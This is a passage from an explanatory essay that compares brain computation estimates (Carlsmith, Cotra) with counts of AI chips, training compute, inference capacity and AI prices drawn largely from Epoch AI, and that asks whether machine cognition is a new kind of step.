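A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. This may take a significant amount of computation even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, because the simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, while a typical synapse gets at most one spike a second. The amount of computation depends on how detailed the neuron model has to be.

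| Model of a neuron | Computation per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in artificial networks | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13 FLOP every 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of currents through the cell's membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer neural network imitating one cell | 10⁷ FLOP every 1 ms | about 10²¹ |

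Carlsmith guessed that the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of neurons is more detailed than necessary. He allowed another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which does not change the range. He thought the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, would add little because most are slower, less precisely targeted or rarer than spikes.

He concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is a plausible range, that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance that the job needs more than 10²¹ is below 10%. He also said that these numbers "should be held lightly".

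Estimating the brain's computing power by counting its synapses may give far too high a figure. Carlsmith tried the same method on a V100, imagining an investigator who doesn't know how the chip works. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and about 10⁹ clock ticks per second, so assuming one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can actually do.

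### How much a single neuron computes

The estimate could also be far too low, as the last row of the table suggests. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron from the brain's cortex. This took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, and running it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor. When they removed its effects from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. If every neuron in the brain needed the larger network, the total would be about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to the peak 16-bit performance of half a million Rubins.

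Carlsmith took this seriously but gave it limited weight, partly because a smaller network might do as well. He also pointed out that predicting a system can take more computation than the system could perform for us. For example, forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, which can't itself be used for such computation. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, teaching a real neuron of this type a task within the network's abilities, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons compute much more than the simple models allow.

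The anatomy of neurons offers a counterargument. Much of a neuron's extra computation would happen in its dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs. If each addition takes 1 FLOP and each nonlinear step takes 10, a neuron that sums 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear step needs 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches instead each sum 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear step before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. A branching tree can't have more junctions than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

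But this comparison assumes that the model was already updating every input at every time step. Carlsmith counts only the computation triggered by spikes, so updating the branches every millisecond could raise his estimate a hundredfold or more. Counting spikes rather than time steps makes a large difference even without any allowance for complicated neurons, since one FLOP per synapse per millisecond would come to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

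### Tissue, energy and communication

Carlsmith's other methods replace some of these assumptions with others. One is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up the computing power required to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina, which has turned out to do more than detect edges and movement. For example, it anticipates motion and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's spikes imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

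These networks may use more computation than necessary, though. One of them needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict how 2,500 cells respond to an image of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, needs about half that to label ten much larger colour images a second.

Carlsmith also scaled up from that classifier. His middle case assumes that labelling images uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and that fully matching humans at the task would take 100 times the classifier's computation. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He admits that he more or less made up both numbers. He also says that asking what fraction of the brain the task uses may not make sense, and compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

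The brain's energy use gives a rough upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to replace it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, or about 10²¹ operations on 8-bit numbers. The limit isn't strict, because computations that erase nothing aren't subject to Landauer's minimum. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked about it still thought the true requirement was lower, many of them by several orders of magnitude. The 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s implied by the seven-layer networks is above this limit, which suggests that those networks are an inefficient way to describe what neurons do.

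The last method uses communication. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, estimated how many signals per second pass along the brain's connections (0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴) and compared this with a few computers, which managed about 1.7 billion signals per second for every trillion FLOP/s. A brain with the same ratio would do about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith hadn't checked this estimate and gave it little attention. One weakness of the method is that the answer depends on how engineers balance arithmetic and data movement in their computers. Arithmetic has grown faster than data movement, so the same method applied to newer machines would probably give a higher figure for the brain.

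All of these methods are about matching what the brain achieves. Emulation, meaning a simulation that copies the brain's workings, can require vastly more computing power. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives estimates from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. The three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible would require 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s (AI Impacts, 2015).

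The predicted dates vary just as widely. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy the first level, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, by 2019 on the trend for supercomputers, or by 2042 on the trend for ordinary computers. The earlier date was wrong, since even in 2023 a million dollars bought only 33 H100s at $30,000 each, which together reach about 3% of that level at 16 bits.

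### One Rubin against one brain

A Rubin chip's dense 16-bit peak is 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is equivalent to four brains on Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, 0.04 brains at the top of his range (10¹⁷), and 400 at the bottom (10¹³).

Other choices change the result by less. At 40% utilisation, the estimate falls from four brains to 1.6. It rises to about 17 for a Rubin at its dense 8-bit peak, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

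The comparison looks very different on other measures. The memory figures below allow 4.7 bits per synapse, a minimum according to one study that Carlsmith cites. The last row assumes that each spike requires reading a synapse's strength once.

| Measure | Brain | Rubin | Brains per Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (16-bit) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.04 to 400 |
| Power | 20 W | 2,300 W (reported) | 115 |
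| Memory | 59 to 590 TB | 0.288 TB | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
| Memory traffic | 6 to 590 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 0.03 to 3 |

On the central estimate, the brain performs about 29 times as many operations per joule as Rubin does at 16 bits. If the brain's work is equivalent to only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the ranking reverses and Rubin is 3.5 times as efficient. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the brain is about 2,900 times as efficient. Even with the brain ahead, the electricity needed to match it costs little. On the central estimate, a quarter of a Rubin does as much computing as one brain and draws 575 watts, which costs about 6 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

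The chip falls furthest behind the brain in memory. Storing the strengths of all the brain's synapses would take roughly 200 to 2,000 Rubins. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step.

The brain also stores each synapse's strength where it is used, so it doesn't wait for weights as a GPU does. The Rubin in the earlier single-user example reached only 4% of the central estimate for the brain. Batching requests so that they share weights recovers much of that loss, but brains can't do this because no two have the same synapses.

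Sending signals between chips would be less of a problem. The brain's neurons fire about 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times a second in total, and 5 bytes are enough to identify which neuron fired. A list of all the brain's spikes would therefore take 50 to 500 gigabytes per second, which every Rubin could receive over its 1,500-gigabyte-per-second link. However, those links join only the 72 GPUs in a rack, and the synapses would need at least three racks.

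An AI system may need far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Like the FLOP/s figures, these amounts would probably be enough, but the minimum could be much lower.

### From running a brain to training one

Carlsmith's estimate covers running a trained system, but not training it. His colleague Ajeya Cotra addressed training in the 2020 draft report mentioned earlier, using a method known as biological anchors. She tried to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's.

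One of her anchors is a human lifetime. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Another is evolution. She estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors and the animals that lived alongside them did about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

She put most of her weight on anchors in between. These assume an artificial network of roughly the size that the brain estimates suggest, and use scaling laws to estimate how many examples it must learn from. The compute required also depends on how long the network must run on each example before its performance can be scored. Suppose the network uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second of experience and needs 10¹⁴ examples (round numbers for illustration). Training then requires 10²⁹ FLOP if each example lasts a second, and almost 10³⁴ if each lasts a day.

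Cotra then projected hardware prices, algorithms and budgets to estimate when a developer could pay for each anchor. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough, and partly because training with quick feedback looked more promising. In a discussion in late 2023 she gave a median of about 13 years for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs, an earlier date but for a different milestone.

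The lifetime anchor has already failed as a literal forecast. Training Llama 3-70B took about six lifetimes' worth of compute by this measure, GPT-4 about 20, and GPT-4.5 somewhere between 120 and 570. None of them set off anything like an industrial revolution. Cotra had given this anchor little weight because a newborn's brain is the product of evolution, so a human childhood isn't training from scratch.

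It is an open question how much of evolution's search developers must repeat. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. But a small program can still be very hard to find. Developers have advantages over evolution because they choose what to select for, can adjust every weight after each batch of examples, and train on text that already contains much of what people have worked out. Nobody knows how many of the 17 orders of magnitude between the computation in a lifetime and in evolution these advantages eliminate.

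The statistical studies showed that her assumption about hardware prices has held up, but the algorithmic progress she assumed looks too slow. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 2.1× a year. Over ten years, halving the requirement every 2.5 years would make training 16 times as efficient, while a gain of 2.1× a year would make it about 1,700 times as efficient. This difference matters as much as a hundredfold error in the brain estimate would.

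The method was useful in one respect because it turned a vague question into assumptions that people could check one at a time. But the date it gave depended less on the brain estimate than on whether a task gives feedback within a second or a day, and neuroscience offers little evidence about feedback times. With the largest training runs growing 4× a year, Carlsmith's entire 10,000× range of estimates for the brain's computing power shifts the date by less than seven years.

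### Enough hardware and the right software

Simulating a nervous system takes knowledge of its neurons as well as computing power, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Modelling those neurons in Hodgkin–Huxley detail takes less than 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, so one Rubin has enough computing power, in principle, to simulate about 11 million worms. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, because researchers did not know enough about what the neurons do.

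This doesn't contradict Carlsmith's estimate, which is only about how much hardware would be enough once the software exists. He compares the brain to the only bridge across a river. A builder can study it to work out how many bricks would be enough for another bridge, but a better design might need far fewer, and knowing the number isn't enough to know how to build one.

I think this reply is right... 

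as far as it goes, but it makes the estimate hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the software. Success is easier to interpret. A 70-billion-parameter language model that writes 20 tokens a second, much faster than a person types, uses about 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.3% of the central brain figure. For that kind of writing, 10¹⁵ is evidently more than enough. Carlsmith's figure has to cover everything else a brain can do as well, including tasks at which such a model still fails.

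## How much AI compute exists, and how much machine work it buys

Once a program does useful work, its owner can run it on every available chip, so the amount of machine work in the world depends on the number of chips as well as their speed. No government or company publishes the worldwide total. Epoch AI estimates it one chip designer at a time, using different evidence for each.

### Counting chips that companies don't report

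Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI computing but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by working out from the company's statements which models it was shipping, then dividing the revenue by reported and estimated prices. If a quarter's revenue is $30 billion, an average price of $30,000 implies that Nvidia sold a million chips, and $25,000 implies 1.2 million. Nvidia has provided one good check on this method by stating that it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025.

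You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe the evidence for the other designers, which is weaker.

| Designer | Starting evidence | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue from AI computing | Average prices |
| AMD | Data-centre revenue, which includes ordinary CPUs | The AI chips' share, somewhere between 25% and 40% in one quarter of 2025 |
| Google | Revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs | Google's share of the revenue, and the price of a TPU |
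| Amazon | Satellite data and company statements about two sites | The share of all Amazon's chips that are at those sites |
| Huawei | Analysts' production estimates | Estimates for 2025 that run from 200,000 chips to about 800,000 |

Estimating Google's chip count takes the most steps. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2024 financial year and has said that 65–70% of such revenue comes from custom accelerators, with the rest from networking. That leaves $8 to $8.5 billion for accelerators, of which Google paid an undisclosed part. To convert revenue into a number of chips, You and colleagues estimate a TPU's price from the cost of its components plus an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. An error at any step carries through to the final count.

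The count of Amazon's chips starts from its buildings. Satellite images show how far construction has got, and permits can reveal how much power a site will draw, which limits the number of chips it can hold. Two campuses that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. You et al. judge that this is roughly half of all Trainium2s, because Anthropic is by far the largest user and Amazon's revenue from renting them out jumped when the campuses opened. They therefore put the total at 2 to 3 million. The images support the 1.3 million figure fairly well, but the total also depends on the judgement that the campuses hold about half the chips.

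Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate of a million chips means a range of about 670,000 to 1.5 million. Epoch counts chips when they are delivered, which may be months before the building that will house them is finished. It also leaves out chips from smaller designers and doesn't subtract retired chips, though retirement matters little so far because most of the world's AI chips are less than two years old.

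### The stock and how fast it grows

By January 2026, Epoch AI had counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which need over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A later estimate implies about 21 million at the end of 2025. The January total probably missed some sales from the last quarter of that year.

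The number of physical chips happens to be similar, at about 20 million AI chips in data centres, according to a press article that cites Epoch AI and is quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The separate counts are consistent with this. Nvidia's 7 million, Amazon's 3 to 3.5 million of all types and Huawei's 1.25 million total more than 11 million, without counting Google's and AMD's chips or Nvidia's older ones.

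The same article projects that the number will double every nine months and reach 200 million by the end of 2028. But nine months is Epoch AI's doubling time for the total computing power of new chips, which grows partly because each chip improves. If computing power grows 2.5× a year and performance per chip grows 1.6×, the number of chips grows only about 1.6×. At that rate, 20 million chips would become roughly 60 million in two and a half years. The 200 million figure makes more sense as a count of H100-equivalents.

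The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing about 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT's success sharply increased demand for H100s. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia ships its Rubin chips in volume.

This is slower than the 3.4× a year that Epoch AI had earlier estimated for total capacity, but this rate is for new sales, while the earlier one is for everything sold so far. The next table shows how the two are related, setting sales in 2022 to 1 and then applying growth of 6× for one year and 2.5× for each year after that.

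| Year | New capacity | Total capacity | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2023 | 6 | 7 | 7.0× |
| 2024 | 15 | 22 | 3.1× |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 153 | 2.6× |

The 2023 surge raises the total's average growth rate for years afterwards, but the total must eventually grow at the same rate as sales. It seems to have nearly reached that rate. The total grew 2.6× from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

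Forecasts that assume compute will keep growing 3.4× a year are therefore too optimistic. At 2.5× a year, a developer with a tenth of the world's supply would have 100 million H100-equivalents in early 2030, about a year later than at 3.4×. That is still just in time for the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

### Who makes the chips and where they are

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. Amazon's 2.5 million Trainium2s are equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025. Huawei produced about 710,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025 combined, or 3%, according to an estimate by You and colleagues.

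Google's share is rising. In its third fiscal quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google TPUs, with computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Those shipments provided more computing power than all the Trainium2s Amazon had deployed by the end of 2025.

About 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, who used Epoch AI's data on chip imports. Developers can rent chips in other countries, so import data don't show where the users are. Smuggling also distorts the records. Chinese trade data show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia's own data show only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the gap consistent with smuggling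 but not proof of it. At the recorded prices of $80,000 to $150,000 per server, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to roughly 21,000 to 40,000 servers.

The largest single site's capacity has grown faster than the world total. In August 2024 the largest site was a Google campus with 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has since doubled about every seven months (Epoch AI's estimate). By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. That is about 3% of the world total, if the total has kept growing 2.6× a year.

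The record may now grow more slowly. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but the record would be about 6 million by then if it kept doubling every seven months. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a site large enough to stay on trend would probably have to be under construction already.

### How much goes to training

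The companies that build the leading models use less than half of AI computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025. The AI chips sold by then needed over 10 gigawatts, or roughly twice that with servers, cooling and buildings included, so OpenAI had about a tenth of the total.

That share is growing. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this would be about four times as much computing power as a year earlier. With the world total growing 2.6× over the same year, OpenAI's share would rise from about 10% to about 15%.

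Leading developers increased the compute in their largest language-model training runs about 5× a year from 2020 onwards, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. Epoch AI attributes this to more chips, better chips and longer runs. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of another Epoch AI study, allows a rough split. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year, and their number of chips grew 1.6×. Performance per chip must then have grown about 1.6× too, which leaves a factor of two:

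1.6 (more chips) × 1.6 (better chips) × 2 (longer runs and better use of the chips) ≈ 5

The last factor is a remainder, so besides longer runs it includes higher utilisation, lower precision and any errors in the other two factors. Runs can't keep getting longer at this pace. If they started at 100 days and doubled in length every year, a run begun three years later would take 800 days, and its chips would be out of date before it ended.

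Spending on these training runs has grown 3.5× a year while their compute has grown 5×, so a dollar buys 43% more training compute each year. This is close to the 41% annual improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues found in the price-performance of Nvidia's chips at launch.

Even the largest known training runs are small compared with the capacity of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At 40% utilisation, all the AI chips that existed at the end of that year could have done this in about 17 hours. Most of the world's AI computing must therefore go to other work, such as answering users, running experiments and generating training data. If the largest runs keep growing 5× a year and the hardware 2.6×, in four years the largest run would need all the world's AI chips for more than nine days, or a tenth of them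 for about three months.

### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI has also worked out how many tokens the world's chips could generate per second. It assumed that all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s, in 48,000 racks of 72, ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. It also assumed that each request had a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB. A GB200 rack reads 576 TB per second, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, and the 1,000 passes needed for the answers take 0.87 seconds. Each request in the batch adds half a millisecond for reading its stored context. The arithmetic for the prompt and answer takes 1.5 milliseconds per request. The chips can calculate and read memory at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For a batch of *B* requests, the time in milliseconds is

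*t* = the greater of 1.5*B* and 869 + 0.5*B*

The two are equal at about 870 requests. Batches larger than that bring no further gain, and the rack generates 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second.

Real racks are slower. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 timed runs of a similar version of Kimi and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. After accounting for these losses and the speedup from speculative decoding, it estimated that one rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second and all the racks together produce 20 billion.

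The total falls with longer prompts, to 6 billion tokens a second at 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million at 128,000, which is more typical of coding agents. Epoch AI required at least 35 tokens a second for each user, so 500 million is enough for at most 14 million users at once.

AI providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second in early 2026, by one estimate that Epoch AI cites. If eight of every nine tokens were input, as in the short requests, about 560 million a second were output. For short prompts, the Blackwell racks alone could have produced 36 times as much. With demand growing 10× a year and supply 3.4×, demand would take more than three years to catch up. But if all that output had come from requests with 128,000-token prompts, demand would already have exceeded what the racks could supply. Many of the racks were also being used for training and research.

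### Capacity for agents grew faster than FLOP/s

New chips have increased the capacity to run agents more than they have increased arithmetic speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the Inference Performance Index to every AI chip sold. The index rates chips by how many long-context requests they can serve at once. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, capacity by this measure grew 4.6× (90% interval: 4.2× to 5.1×), while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6×.

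The difference comes mostly from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By mid-2026, Blackwells made up half of the world's 8-bit computing power but 73% of its capacity for running agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Per unit of 8-bit computing power, Blackwells could therefore serve 2.7 times as many agents as other chips on average. Google's newest TPUs made up another 14% of the agent capacity.

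The interval covers uncertainty about how many chips companies sold, but not about whether the index is right. If the index overrates Blackwells relative to older chips, 4.6× is too high.

Growth will probably slow in any case. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't grow faster than sales of new capacity for long. Rubin is also a smaller improvement on the index than Blackwell was.

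### How many agents could run at once

Li has also estimated how many AI agents could run on the chips that suppliers will have shipped by the end of 2027. According to Stewart's summary, these chips could run 30 to 170 million agents at once using the leading models, or nearly 2 billion using a cheap one. The calculation has four main steps.

1. Estimate how many chips of each type suppliers will ship from 2025 to 2027, and multiply by the memory on each. The past part of this is uncertain too, because Epoch AI's sales data combine the H100 with the H200, which has 76% more memory.
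2. Estimate how much of that memory one working agent occupies, given its model's weights and its stored context.
3. Divide the first number by the second. Claude Fable 5, a leading model from Anthropic, gives 30 to 60 million agents, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, gives 1.9 billion.
4. Convert agents to workers by hours. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job, so 30 to 170 million agents supply the hours of about 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

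Memory per agent matters most, since the choice of model alone changes the answer at least thirtyfold. Anthropic doesn't publish the size or design of its models, so estimates of memory per agent are especially uncertain for Claude.

AgentPerf, a timed test by Artificial Analysis, gives a check on the upper figure of 1.9 billion agents. At the test's easiest speed level, one GB300 served 57.5 coding agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million GB300s, or about 83 million H100-equivalents. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, suppliers will ship about 120 million H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027. The agents would fully occupy about two thirds of that hardware.

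Other estimates differ mainly in what they assume about software. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, concluded that OpenAI alone already had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but only for a narrow set of tasks. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed. That is equivalent to 50 million at human speed, or more than 800 million if the company used all its chips. The larger figure exceeds Li's estimate for leading models running on all the world's chips. The scenario assumes large efficiency gains from better algorithms and specialised inference chips, so its figure is more a forecast about software than about hardware.

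Converting agents to workers by hours also assumes that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's. *Counting AGIs* makes this assumption explicit by saying that a hundred million AGIs (AIs with human-level general ability), each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. Li's range for the leading models is one to five times that workforce, measured in hours. But an agent that fails half its tasks supplies less than half the value of its hours, because someone has to find the failures, while an agent that writes a day's code in ten minutes supplies far more. Memory and FLOP/s don't determine which case is more typical.

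### The price of a fixed ability

How much of this capacity people use depends partly on price. According to Stewart, *The plunging price of thought*, by David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance fell about 47% a quarter over three years. That is about a 13-fold drop each year (1/0.53⁴ ≈ 13). By Roodman and Emberson's comparison, the price of AI fell four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries.

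Some estimates are higher and others lower. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, while prices for other milestones fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found only a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. Over three years, a 5-fold annual fall makes the same ability 125 times cheaper, a 13-fold fall about 2,200 times and a 40-fold fall 64,000 times.

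Much of the disagreement is about which price to measure. Epoch AI's earlier study used the price per million tokens, while Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used the cost of running the whole benchmark. The two can change at very different rates because newer models often reason at length before answering, which uses more tokens. Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, for one cent, while a new one charges $1 per million but uses 4,000 tokens, for 0.4 cents. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the price per answer, which is what someone who wants the question answered pays, has fallen only 2.5-fold.

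The measured fall in price also depends on the choice of milestone. The first model to reach a difficult score is usually large and expensive, and smaller models often follow within months, so a price series that starts with the first model falls steeply at first. Epoch AI found the fastest falls in the most recent year of its data and warned that they might not continue. A small model that matches a larger one on a particular test may still be worse at other work, so the price of equal ability may have fallen less than the price of an equal score.

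The 5- to 10-fold estimate is the better of the two older ones for buyers who need real work done, because it includes the extra tokens. The 13-fold figure is close to it, and some of the difference may come from its running into 2026.

Better chips explain only a small part of any of these rates. The average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023, which accounts for a factor of 1.49 in a 13-fold fall. The remaining factor of 8.7 has to come from better models, better serving software, lower profit margins and improvements that peak performance doesn't capture, such as the GB300's extra memory.

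Meanwhile, the cost of using the best available model has gone up. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, spending rose along with scores, and at a constant cost scores improved only about half as fast as they did overall. Bills can grow even as tokens get cheaper, because users spend much of the saving on longer reasoning and harder tasks.

### Whether buyers will pay for it

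Customers already spend heavily on machine work. Stewart gives annual revenue rates of about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, or around $75,000 over a working year, so it presumably finds the output valuable. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month, though this is weaker evidence because OpenAI doesn't pay those prices.

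The agent estimates imply much more spending than this. Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana cost about $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each including the buildings. At that rate, a GB300, which counts as 2.5 H100s, would cost $125,000. Divided among 57.5 agents running constantly for five years, that is about 5 cents per agent-hour, before electricity. Li estimates that an agent on a leading model uses 11 to 63 times as much hardware, so it would cost roughly 55 cents to $3 an hour.

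These wages are low, but there are a great many hours to sell. The 83 million H100-equivalents needed for 1.9 billion cheap agents would cost about $4 trillion at the same rate, or around $800 billion a year over five years. Prices will have fallen by 2027, so the actual cost may be closer to half that. Even $400 billion a year is almost four times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that covers only the hardware.

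OpenAI has the same gap between spending and revenue. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025 and more than a year's revenue at the $40 billion rate. Part of that pays for research and training, which earn money later if at all. The purchases show that investors expect demand for machine work to grow several-fold, but revenue is not yet high enough to confirm that expectation.

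## Is applying compute to cognition a new kind of step?

Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations, and machines have been taking over office work ever since. Agents that work for a few dollars an hour could be one more stage of that process. The argument that they are something new has four premises:

1. Earlier computers made a task cheap only if a programmer could write it down as rules.
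2. Models that learn from examples can also do work that takes judgement, language or design.
3. Once such a model exists, its owner can copy it onto any suitable chip, so anyone with money can buy more of this work in the way they buy more hardware.
4. Some of this work improves the hardware and the models themselves.

If all four are true, buying chips is a way of adding workers, including researchers, much faster than any population grows.

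People who call this a new kind of step can mean quite different things by it:

- Computers can do a class of tasks that they could not do before.
- Technology or the economy will grow much faster than it did in the past century.
- Progress in AI will feed on itself, and will keep speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips.

Applying compute to a new class of tasks wouldn't necessarily speed up growth, because something else may be limiting growth. Growth could also speed up without reinforcing itself, if factories kept producing more machine workers. So each claim needs its own evidence.

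### Work that nobody could write down as rules

The premise about rules comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. Bookkeeping and repetitive assembly were routine. Medical diagnosis, legal writing and testing hypotheses were not, because nobody could state the rules that an expert follows. The economists found that between 1960 and 1998, American industries that adopted computers faster also moved more of their labour out of routine tasks and into non-routine cognitive ones, as computers replaced clerks and made analysts more productive.

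A learned model avoids the obstacle by learning from examples of the work, so nobody has to state the rules. Whatever rules the expert followed end up in the model's weights.

Computers did cognitive work before today's language models, and the main change is mostly in how many kinds of work one system can do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion at chess, a game that many people thought required judgement, by using fast search in place of most of that judgement. Banks were already using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. But each of those systems did one job, and its engineers had to design or train it for that job. One language model can draft a contract, suggest a diagnosis and write a program with the same weights.

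In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research group Forethought cite a test of PhD-level science questions on which GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. Eighteen months later, the best reasoning models outscored experts. On a set of machine-learning problems, models matched specialists at time limits of up to about four hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse caution that these problems are well defined and give quick feedback, while a working researcher has to choose the problem and may wait days for a result.

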